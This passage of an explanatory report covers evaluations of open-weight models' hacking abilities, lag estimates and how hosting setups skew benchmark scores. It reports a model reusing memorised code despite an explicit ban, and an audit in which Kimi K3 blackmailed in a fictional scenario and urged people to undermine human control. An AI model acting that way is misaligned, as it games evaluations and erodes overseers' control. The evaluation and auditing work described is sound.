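| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
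| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics) | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |

The mathematics test is saturated, with all five models above 95%. The models differ in hacking and on PortBench. The open-weight models would appear to have caught up to a reader who looked only at the last two rows.

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI also disagreed with DeepSeek in this way, over a broader claim.

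UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 on separate tasks and got a similar result. On the 70 short tasks, the model performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI estimates from these two comparisons that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a five-month-old model on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it fell below Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and hadn't been among the best at hacking even when new.

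UK AISI has fewer networks than short tasks, so it regards the network result as weaker evidence. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so its results probably underestimate them slightly.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then got stuck. UK AISI can't tell from this whether the model lacked a particular skill or failed to keep track of a long plan. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) points towards the second explanation. GLM-5.2 solved demanding short tasks with technical depth comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It solved none of the CyScenarioBench attacks, where those three did better, because it completed the first stage or two and then failed to build on them. Two evaluators using different tests found that the model stalled partway through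 multi-stage attacks, so this weakness is unlikely to be specific to one test network.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes report a score of 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. (CAISI's own report had given GLM-5.2 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9, so the same model on the same benchmark can move by more than the stated error.)

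Kimi K3 earned all of that 32% from the earlier stages of an exploit. It achieved arbitrary code execution, a complete takeover, on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on 20 on average.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models had done so in six or seven out of ten. Kimi K3's one success shows that it can complete the attack, but with only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is wide, from under 1% to about 45%.

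The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, provided somebody directs it and gives it a way in. They also noted that nobody defends the simulated network, that the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and that the designers made sure a path to the end exists. The model can therefore fail and try again without consequence. At a true success rate of one in ten, seven independent attempts would give it a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once, but on a real network the first failure might get the attacker noticed.

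Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) adds that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a CyScenarioBench attack. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model of any kind had solved one. Kimi K3 made some progress on the real products in FrontierCyber but had no verified success.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published its own scores. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, the company reported 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Anthropic's restricted model Mythos 5, and 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Z.ai said it had used GLM-5.2's base model and trained it for longer on more varied tasks.

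CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking to date and put it about four months behind the leading American systems (*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, The Straits Times).

Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which said that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had five months earlier. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the results. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference, about 1.5 percentage points, could easily be due to chance. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3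 took full control of the program's execution in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had done so in none.

Anthropic's 12% and Z.ai's 54.4% both come from ExploitBench but don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic counted only finished exploits, while the usual score also gives credit for each earlier stage. If Z.ai used the usual score, its result also fits Anthropic's finding that the two models are about equal, since CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

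Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells access to closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and the argument that such abilities need controlled access also supports its business model. Z.ai also has a reason to report high scores, since it wants customers to believe that GLM-5.3 is nearly as good as Mythos. Agreement between the two companies is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem, and the government tests matter more. Besides CAISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute has tested GLM-5.3. It reported on 30 October that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

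Irregular's October results were also the best it had recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 CyScenarioBench attacks at least once. Leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate assessments, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, but the sets of attacks differed, so the completion rates are not directly comparable.

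Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code, asked GLM-5.3 to find them and then reviewed the transcripts. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original can spot the planted flaw by comparison. In some of these runs, the memory only confirmed what the model had already found, so these successes can't all be discounted. Irregular has seen closed models use memory this way too, and cutting off internet access doesn't prevent it. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular explicitly forbade it.

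### What a lag in months measures

CAISI puts GLM-5.3 four months behind, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it six to seven months behind using a separate index from the research group Epoch AI. Both estimates could be right, because the lag depends on the tests, on which closed models count as the frontier and on how the evaluator makes the comparison. UK AISI matches a model to an earlier closed one. CAISI also fits straight trend lines through each country's record-setting models and measures the lag as the horizontal distance between a model and the American line.

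A model's lag in months is its gap in points divided by the number of points closed models gain each month. A model 200 points behind is four months behind if closed models gain 50 points a month, and eight months behind if they gain 25.

A lag can also stay the same while the models become much more capable. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier on CAISI's cyber tests, since it matched a February model in June. GLM-5.3 was also about four months behind, but it could build complete exploits and was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at exploit development by the Japanese institute's measure. Frontier models had improved sharply in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the open-weight models then improved too.

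A lag measures how far apart models are in time, but it doesn't measure harm. A four-month lag is harmless if the leading model can't break into anything, but may not be if that model can take over a browser. UK AISI uses the figure more modestly, to estimate how long defenders with access to the best closed models have to prepare before similar abilities become available to everybody. Months are the right unit for that purpose, but the estimate assumes that the next open-weight model will follow after about the same lag, and UK AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps.

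### A model alone and a model with a person

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones by carrying out every step itself. The result is direct evidence of autonomous capability under the conditions of the test, and interpreting it doesn't require guessing what a user might have done with the model's advice.

Autonomous success also makes a score a better guide to uplift. If a model can do a whole job, an unskilled person needs only to set it up, point it at a target and wait. The person's success rate should then approach the model's own, and the uplift would be roughly that rate minus the rate the person could have achieved with other tools. This estimate is rough because the test gives the model its first access to the network, which a real attacker would have to find.

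A model's partial success on a benchmark does not show how much it would help a particular user. GLM-5.2 stalls at step 11 of 32 and completes no attacks. A practised hacker who knows how to get past step 11 might do so in a few minutes, hand the work back to the model and save most of a day, while a novice would be stuck at the same step as the model. A high score does not guarantee much help either, because an expert may already have software that does the job. In that case, a model that solves the task alone adds convenience and perhaps speed.

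Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks that the focus on the hardest tasks misses how crime works, because no single task limits most of the criminal economy. A cheap model on private hardware could help a little with many tasks, while people supervise teams of agents and step in when needed. If he's right, a model could change cybercrime a great deal even if it scored zero on complete exploits. But this is an argument about how attackers would use such models, and measuring that would require actual users.

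Anthropic took a partial step towards measuring uplift by pairing GLM-5.3 with its own researchers. In one session, the model found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a working exploit. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two known flaws in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in fees. These sessions are closer to real use than any benchmark score. But the participants were security researchers, and the 20 minutes is the attention the model needed from them, not the time it saved them. Measuring the time saved would require a comparison group.

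## How the hosting provider changes what is tested

Running a large open-weight model takes more hardware than most people own. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at four bits each. Most users and many evaluators therefore send their requests to a hosting company that has downloaded the weights. Each request goes to an endpoint, which is an address for one version of a model. *GLM-5.2 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, a page by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, lists 17 endpoints for GLM-5.2 from 16 companies, including two from Baseten.

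Each hosting provider chooses its own software and settings. When an evaluator tests a model through a provider, the score depends on those choices as well as on the model's weights.

### From published weights to an answer

A host first loads the weights into an inference engine, the program that does the model's calculations. vLLM and SGLang are widely used open-source engines. The host may also quantise the weights, storing them at lower precision so that the model costs less to run. A four-bit number can take only 16 values, so the host rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the values are 0.05 apart, for example, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15.

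Errors this small rarely change a short answer. But a reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and each token depends on the ones before it. If quantisation changed one token in 10,000, a 50,000-token response would contain about five changes. Most would do no harm, but one might be a lost minus sign. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces a set of tests for companies hosting its Kimi models. The tests include competition mathematics partly because long answers reveal quantisation damage that short benchmarks miss.

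A host can run some models at low precision without altering them, because the developer released the weights that way. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b largely in a four-bit format, and Moonshot's official Kimi K3 weights use the same format.

The host's software turns a conversation into a single string of text, with markers showing who wrote each part, before the model reads it. The chat template, a small file that developers publish with the weights, specifies the format. A faulty template gives the model text in a format it didn't see in training. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's own tool-calling results with Kimi K2 on vLLM, and recommends using only copies of the model with a corrected template. Someone who downloaded K2 before the correction could get worse results from the same weights.

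The host can also insert a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message, without showing it to the customer. An instruction to keep answers short might lower a mathematics score, and an instruction to avoid medical topics would make the model itself seem cautious.

Next, the engine generates the answer one token at a time. The model gives each possible next token i a number zᵢ, and the engine converts these numbers into probabilities:

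pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

The customer or the host sets the temperature, T. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is e^((z₁ − z₂)/T), where z₁ and z₂ are the tokens' logits. If one token is four times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is 16 times as likely at 0.5 and twice as likely at 2. Moonshot found that wrong settings of this kind explained a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported for Kimi K2 Thinking. Its own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 when the model is reasoning.

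Hosts also limit how much a model can read and write. The GLM-5.2 endpoints have input limits ranging from 262,000 to about a million tokens. DeepInfra lets Kimi K3 write up to 1,048,576 tokens, but stops it at 65,536 if the customer doesn't specify a limit. That default is a third lower than the 98,304 tokens Moonshot allows the earlier Kimi K2.6 on competition mathematics. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning gives no final answer, and most harnesses mark it wrong.

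In agentic tests, the host must also detect the model's tool requests, which are written as text. A program called a parser extracts the tool's name and inputs from each request. If the parser misreads the text, the tool doesn't run. Even rare errors matter in a long task. A parser that fails on 2% of requests gets through 50 requests without a mistake only 36% of the time. An agent can sometimes detect the failure and try again, but that uses up turns and tokens.

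Finally, the host may filter questions or answers. A filter that blocks biology questions can reduce a capable model's score to nearly zero. It can also make a model that would have answered every question appear to refuse.

### Routers, updates and lost requests

A router, such as the one the BixBench3 study used for GLM-5.2, forwards each request to one of several hosts. Suppose a model would score 50% on a test through each of four hosts and 36.5% through a fifth, and the router sends each host a fifth of the questions. The reported score will be 47.3%, which matches none of the five hosts' scores. The router may also switch hosts partway through a task with many steps.

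Hosts change their software, often without telling customers. The model behind a name can change too. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* distinguishes the original April release of DeepSeek V4 Pro from a newer one called 0813, so an evaluator who records only "DeepSeek V4 Pro" has not identified which release they tested.

Two of the 21 open-weight models tested in *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) disappeared from their endpoints during the study, and a third stopped responding. The team ran the models on 17 tasks, mostly building scientific workflows, and recorded 82 infrastructure defects that could have changed a score. Of these, 41 had first looked like model failures. Most of the defects, 55 of the 82, were in the team's own harness or grader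 rather than the hosts' systems. The scores alone couldn't show where a failure came from, because a timeout, a truncated answer and a request that never reached the model all scored near zero.

Failed requests are common enough to affect benchmark scores. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* reports error rates, including rate limits and timeouts, from zero at several hosts to 31.6% at DeepInfra. At DeepInfra's rate, a harness that marked failed requests as wrong answers without retrying them would lower a score of 60% to 41%.

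### How much hosts differ

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis compared companies hosting gpt-oss-120b. It ran the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination 32 times on each endpoint. In *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, Willison (2025) reports that scores varied most between hosts on this test. On GPQA Diamond, run 16 times per endpoint, Amazon Bedrock scored 6.3 percentage points below the leading host, according to the blogger Nils Durner.

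Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a broader comparison, the Endpoint Accuracy Index, in August 2026. It runs the official weights on its own servers, following the developer's recommendations, and uses the result as a reference. Each endpoint then takes the same three tests:

- 500 tool-calling tasks, three times
- 250 hard academic questions, ten times
- 25 questions on long documents, ten times, with about 100,000 tokens of reading per question

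Artificial Analysis runs 4,250 attempts per endpoint. It divides the endpoint's accuracy on each of the three tests by the reference accuracy and averages the ratios. An endpoint that matches the official weights scores 100%.

The average can hide a serious fault. On tool calling, some gpt-oss-120b endpoints got 22% of tasks right, compared with 37% for the reference. An endpoint with that result would still score about 86% overall if it matched the reference exactly on the other two tests.

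Eight hosts have published results for both GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b. The GLM-5.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* and use version 1.0 of the index. The gpt-oss-120b figures use version 1.1, from November 2026.

| Host | GLM-5.2, % of reference | gpt-oss-120b, % of reference |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius | 100 | 102 |
| Novita | 98 | 93 |
| Parasail | 98 | 97 |
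| CoreWeave | 97 | 100 |
| Together AI | 97 | 81 |
| Baseten | 93 | 100 |
| Scaleway | 75 | 98 |
| DeepInfra | 73 | 98 |

Most endpoints score close to the reference, but a few score far below it, and which providers fall short depends on the model. GLM-5.2 loses about a quarter of its accuracy on DeepInfra and Scaleway, while gpt-oss-120b loses almost none. On Together AI, the reverse is true. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a host that is reliable for one model will be reliable for another.

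The advertised precision is also a poor guide to accuracy. DeepInfra and Nebius both label their GLM-5.2 endpoints as four-bit, yet one scores 73% and the other 100%. The two may use different four-bit formats, but four-bit storage doesn't have to reduce accuracy much. Paying more doesn't guarantee a better result either, since Scaleway charges the most of any GLM-5.2 host.

Artificial Analysis attributes many of the losses to more mundane causes. For GLM-5.2, tight output limits cut the model off before it finished reasoning, and the most restrictive endpoints scored half the reference or less on the academic questions. Some gpt-oss-120b endpoints produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same requested setting. Across these two models, the lowest-scoring endpoints produced roughly half as many tokens as the reference. By contrast, most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints matched the reference, and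 DeepSeek's own scored slightly above it.

These percentages shouldn't be applied directly to other benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* explains that the company chose question sets that favour harder items in order to separate endpoints from one another. A host at 73% might lose much less accuracy on short multiple-choice biology questions, or more on a hacking task that runs for hours. Artificial Analysis also requests the longest output each endpoint supports, so an evaluator who accepts the default limit could get lower scores.

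Small differences may be due to chance. Artificial Analysis uses 95% confidence intervals, so even if 15 hosts all matched the reference and their errors were independent, there would be about a 54% chance that at least one would appear to differ from it. Gaps of 20 points or more look much too large to be due to chance.

The results also go out of date. Bedrock trailed on gpt-oss-120b in 2025, but by November 2026 it had the highest score of the 15 hosts, at 104% of the reference. The tests had also changed, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure how much Bedrock improved.

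### Moonshot's checks on other hosts

Besides finding the wrong settings, Moonshot found a marked gap on one benchmark between its own service and third-party hosts. It then tested various hosts and concluded that such differences were widespread. The resulting Kimi Vendor Verifier checks settings and tests image reading, long mathematics, tool use and coding. The full evaluation takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers.

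Its tool-use test grew out of an earlier project, the K2 Vendor Verifier. As EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes it, the program sends a host the same prompts that Moonshot has already run on its own service, then compares when the model called a tool and what it sent. Moonshot summarises agreement about when to call a tool with an F1 score, which balances two kinds of error. Suppose Moonshot's service called a tool on 500 prompts and the host did so on 400, of which 360 were the same. The host's precision is 360/400, or 0.9, and its recall is 360/500, or 0.72. F1 is

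2 × 0.9 × 0.72 / (0.9 + 0.72) = 0.8

This can find a broken parser quickly, without anyone having to judge whether each tool call was a good idea. However, it measures agreement with Moonshot's service, which might differ from the published weights, and Moonshot sells access to Kimi in competition with the hosts it is checking. An independent reference, such as the one Artificial Analysis runs, avoids both problems but still relies on the developer's instructions for running the model.

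### Testing whether two services give the same distribution

A benchmark comparison can miss a change that doesn't affect the score. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) proposed a more general method in *Model Equality Testing*. They collected completions of the same prompts from a host and from reference weights, then used a two-sample test to check whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution.

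Individual completions will usually differ even when the model is identical, because the engine chooses tokens at random. The test therefore compares similarities within and between the two sets. Let k(a, b) be a measure of how similar two pieces of text are. If x and x′ are completions from the host, and y and y′ are completions from the reference, the squared maximum mean discrepancy is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

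where E means the average over many random draws. If the host and the reference have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no", and k is 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. The host gives "yes" 90% of the time and the reference 70%. Two host answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two reference answers with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A host answer matches a reference answer with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. MMD² is therefore 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08.

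MMD² calculated from a finite sample will rarely be exactly zero, so the evaluator needs to know how large a value could arise by chance. The evaluator can estimate this by mixing the two sets together, dividing them at random many times and recalculating MMD² each time. If the original value exceeds 95% of the values from the random splits, the evaluator rejects the idea that the distributions are the same.

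Gao and colleagues' method detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time, using about ten completions per prompt. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. Those hosts and models are now old, but the method works for any model whose weights are public.

A positive result doesn't identify the cause or show that the host's version is worse, because different sampling settings would be enough to produce one. A negative result applies only to the prompts used and the day of the test. If the prompts are encyclopaedia passages, for instance, the test won't detect a filter that acts only on questions about viruses.

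Occasional substitution is especially hard to detect. If a host uses a cheaper model for a random fraction ε of requests, its output distribution differs from the reference by ε times the difference between the two models. MMD² scales with the square of that difference, so substituting 10% of responses gives an MMD² only 1% as large as full substitution would. A host could also avoid detection by recognising the test prompts and sending them to the right model.

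*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that subtle or deliberately disguised model substitutions by a host are hard to detect from text alone. The model's exact token probabilities give stronger evidence, but many hosts don't provide them. An evaluator who runs the weights on private servers doesn't have to detect substitution.

### Three changes at once in an audit of Kimi K3

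*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), an independent audit for Anzen Research, compared two ways of using Kimi K3. In configuration A, requests went through a router to Moonshot's service, with reasoning on and Moonshot's filter active. In configuration B, Together AI ran the official weights with reasoning off and no filter ahead of the model.

K3's results differed greatly between A and B. In a fictional scenario where it could blackmail someone, K3 did so in 4 of 100 runs under A and in 22 or 26 of 100 under B, depending on the grader. On a test of honesty under pressure, it scored 0.94 under A and 0.508 under B. It tried to persuade people to undermine human control in 7% of cases under A and 95% under B.

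Agarwal's discussion links the changes in blackmail and honesty to reasoning, but the design can't support that. The difference between the two configurations is

B − A = effect of turning reasoning off + effect of removing the filter + effect of changing host + interactions

At least three effects, all of unknown size, could have contributed to the measured difference. Reasoning may have made the model behave better. The filter may have blocked some bad responses, leaving blanks that would also raise the honesty score if the grader doesn't count a blank as a lie. The audit also left temperature at each provider's default, so the sampling may have differed.

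The evidence about the filter is better. Under A, 93.1% of the harmless questions from the WMDP biology benchmark got blank responses. A reasoning model can also return a blank when it runs out of tokens, but that is unlikely to explain so many blanks on multiple-choice questions. If an evaluator had counted the blanks as errors, K3 could have scored at most 6.9% on those questions. The audit reports its actual accuracy on the benchmark as 88.9%.

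It would have helped a lot to also run Together AI's version with reasoning on, because comparing that run with B would isolate the effect of reasoning at that host. The difference between that run and A would still combine the effects of Moonshot's filter and its other serving choices, since outsiders can't switch the filter off.

The audit recommends reporting the range across configurations, since a single headline number would be misleading. But it isn't always clear about what the range describes. Its list of runs gives 22% to 26% as the blackmail spread between A and B, while its results section attributes both figures to B.

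### The service and the weights

An evaluator could reasonably choose either configuration A or configuration B, depending on the purpose. A is close to what a customer got from Moonshot in August 2026. B is closer to what someone could do with the downloaded weights, except that they could also turn reasoning on.

An evaluator assessing a service should leave the host's filters, limits and defaults in place, because customers use the service with them. The result applies to that host at that time, as with UK AISI and CAISI's joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 service. But people can sometimes avoid a host's filter by switching to another host, which doesn't require hardware or technical skill. Together AI, for example, was offering K3 without Moonshot's filter.

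To assess the weights themselves, the evaluator should run them with the correct template, the recommended precision and enough tokens to finish, as CAISI largely did by hosting GLM-5.2 on its own servers. If several competent set-ups give different scores, the highest is usually the most relevant to misuse, because a capable user can choose the best set-up. An average over hosts would include scores lowered by broken parsers and short output limits, which such a user could avoid.

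Running a model on private servers doesn't guarantee a faithful result. Durner ran security evaluations of the smaller gpt-oss-20b on two combinations of graphics card and inference software, and the scores sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more. Hardware and software changed together, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the difference.

Most of the serving faults described here lower a model's capability score. If an evaluator attributes a badly configured endpoint's score to the weights, the open-weight model will appear less capable, and further behind closed models, than it is. Filters can lead evaluators to misjudge safeguards in a similar way. Moonshot's filter made K3 seem to refuse 70% of harmless prompts under configuration A, but the weights refused 4% under configuration B, and anyone who downloads K3 gets the weights without the filter.

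## What evaluators record about provider and version

For others to check a score, an evaluator has to identify exactly what produced it. For an open-weight model, the most exact identifier is a file hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash. Hugging Face also gives each saved state of a model's folder a revision number, which covers the chat template and settings as well as the weights. Without a hash or revision number, two evaluators could both accurately report "GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face" after running different files, if Z.ai had corrected something between their downloads.

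Hosts can get different results from the same weights, so readers also need to know who ran the model, what software and settings they used, and whether anyone checked that it was working properly. Published assessments vary a lot in how much of this they include.

### Five assessments compared

The table covers five assessments from 2026: two by CAISI, one by UK AISI and CAISI together, and two by Irregular, which gives the same few details in both. A dash marks information that the evaluator did not publish but may still have in its logs.

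| Field | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Irregular on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision or hash | – | – | – | – |
| Route | Own cloud servers, weights from Hugging Face | CAISI's cloud GPUs | – | Self-hosted |
| Precision | FP8 | – | – | – |
| Inference software | – | – | – | – |
| Sampling settings | Developer's recommendations | Developer's recommendations | – | – |
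| Safeguards | Trained-in refusals active | – | Configuration given for American models only | – |
| Harness | Inspect's ReAct agent | Inspect's ReAct agent | – | – |
| Budget | Weighted tokens, or 300 messages per task | Weighted tokens | 100 million tokens on The Last Ones | – |
| Dates of testing | – | April 2026 | – | – |
| Validation check | GPQA Diamond, AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | – | – |

None of the five gives a revision, a hash or the name of the inference engine. Other details, such as the test date, can sometimes rule out a version. CAISI reported testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, so it can't have used the newer release that hosts label 0813.

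### CAISI's record for GLM-5.2

CAISI gives by far the fullest account. It ran the Hugging Face weights on its own cloud servers and did not use Z.ai's API or any third-party host. It warns that tests through those services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

CAISI ran the FP8 version of GLM-5.2, which stores the weights in eight bits, instead of the 16-bit version. The model has about 750 billion parameters, so this cuts the weights from roughly 1.5 terabytes to 0.75. CAISI chose FP8 because that "seems to be" what Z.ai serves to its own users, citing a listing on OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to hosts. CAISI was right to hedge, because a listing shows only the precision a host advertises, and hosts that advertise the same precision can differ widely in accuracy. Matching Z.ai's service is an odd aim for a test of downloaded weights, because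 anyone with enough hardware can run the 16-bit version.

CAISI used Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 graphics processors. It followed the recommendations of the developer, Z.ai, for temperature, context length, output limit, system prompt and reasoning effort, but doesn't give the values. Someone repeating the test would have to look up the recommendations, which may have changed since June.

The budgets need some decoding. CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive, and half as many on SWE-Bench Verified. Each token the model writes counts in full. Each token of new input counts as 0.23, and every token of input, including text the model has already read, adds another 0.02. An agent reads the whole conversation again at every turn, so its total input grows quickly. Suppose it writes 300,000 tokens, receives 500,000 tokens of new input and reads 20 million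 in total. Its weighted use is

300,000 + 0.23 × 500,000 + 0.02 × 20,000,000 = 815,000

The agent has processed more than 20 million tokens but is still within its budget of one million. UK AISI and CAISI gave models a budget of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones but don't explain how they counted tokens, so readers can't tell how much larger that budget was.

CAISI ran the closed models without system-level safeguards in the capability tests, but used the public versions, which have those safeguards, in the safeguard tests. GPT-5.5's hacking score and its refusals therefore come from two different systems. GLM-5.2 had its trained-in refusals in both sets of tests, and CAISI added no filter for the safeguard tests because someone running the weights privately wouldn't have one.

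The report's cover gives the date as 8 July 2026, the day CAISI completed the assessment, but the text includes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July. Someone must have edited the report after the cover date. That edit is harmless, but without a version number or list of changes, readers can't tell whether anything else changed. The web pages on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 also carry "updated" dates without explaining what the agencies updated.

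### What two reproduced scores can rule out

Before relying on its set-up, CAISI reproduced two results that Z.ai had published for GLM-5.2, on GPQA Diamond and the mathematics competition AIME 2026. It did this to rule out serving errors and verify that FP8 didn't significantly reduce performance.

The check is useful because a badly wrong chat template or a short output limit would probably have lowered both scores. It is weaker evidence about FP8, because CAISI doesn't say which precision Z.ai used for its own results. If Z.ai also ran FP8, the match shows only that two FP8 set-ups agree, and the 16-bit weights might still do better. Small losses would be hard to detect in any case, because CAISI's standard error on GPQA Diamond is 2.0 percentage points.

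A bigger limitation is that both are single-turn tests, in which the model reasons about a question and answers it without calling tools. They therefore don't test the parser or the part of the chat template that formats tool results. They also don't test whether the host keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, which is one of the settings CAISI lists. A server that wrongly deleted this reasoning after every turn could reproduce the GPQA score and still do badly on a long hacking task.

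Single-turn tests also hide the rare faults that accumulate over a long task. If something goes wrong in 0.5% of turns, a single-turn score falls by at most half a point, which nobody would notice. CAISI's ExploitBench runs last up to 300 turns, and the probability that at least one turn goes wrong is

1 − (1 − 0.005)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

About 78% of full-length runs on a server that had passed its check would therefore contain at least one fault, though not always a fatal one.

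One way to check how a model is served is to reproduce a result that involves tools. CAISI ran SWE-Bench Verified, which many developers and evaluators report, but notes that its scores there tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompt, harness and token budget. This explanation is plausible, and CAISI's remark isn't limited to open-weight models. But a broken parser would also lower the score, so the comparison can't be used to check serving. CAISI could separate these causes by running a small set of tasks with the developer's own harness and token budget. Moonshot's tool-calling test for hosts serves a similar purpose for Kimi models.

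### Three routes to GLM-5.2, and an unnamed route to Kimi K3

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's public API, so its results reflect Z.ai's service, including any filter or hidden instructions in place at the time. Irregular and CAISI hosted the model themselves, so no filter at Z.ai could have affected their results. However, Irregular doesn't report the precision, software, settings or token budget it used.

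These omissions limit how confident readers can be in Irregular's main finding that GLM-5.2 had the technical skill for short tasks but went off course in long attacks. A serving fault that builds up over many turns would look much the same. In its later assessment of Kimi K3, Irregular writes that K3 was more consistent than GLM-5.2 in several respects, including interpreting tool feedback correctly. This is most likely because K3 is a better agent, but a faulty template can also garble tool feedback before the model reads it, and Irregular doesn't mention a check that would rule this out.

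UK AISI's similar result doesn't rule out a serving fault either, because two evaluators who downloaded the same template and used the same engine could have the same bug. Nothing suggests this happened, but naming the engine would let readers judge how independent the two results are.

In their joint note on Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI do not state how they accessed the model. They published the note on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They write that they ran only a selective set of cyber tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", but they do not describe the setup. Moonshot was already serving K3 to customers, so the institutes probably used its service in some form. It is unclear whether they had an ordinary account or a special arrangement.

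Because of the hosting constraint, the institutes based K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, while every other model's score drew on a wider range of tasks. They acknowledge that K3's confidence interval is larger as a result. They also report that K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting exploit development, but this finding is hard to interpret without knowing whether requests went through Moonshot's filter. If they did, the filter let them through as well. If Moonshot had switched the filter off for the test, the finding is only about the refusals trained into the weights.

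Moonshot has since published those weights, so the institutes could have repeated the tests on their own servers. They updated the note on 12 August but still didn't specify which access route they used.

### Two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2

CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2 an ExploitBench score of 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. UK AISI and CAISI reported a score of 24% in a note published about two weeks after CAISI completed that report. The benchmark has 41 flaws in both documents.

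If the second score has a similar standard error, the standard error of the difference is 0.9 × √2, or about 1.3 points. The 2.6-point gap is about twice that, which is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

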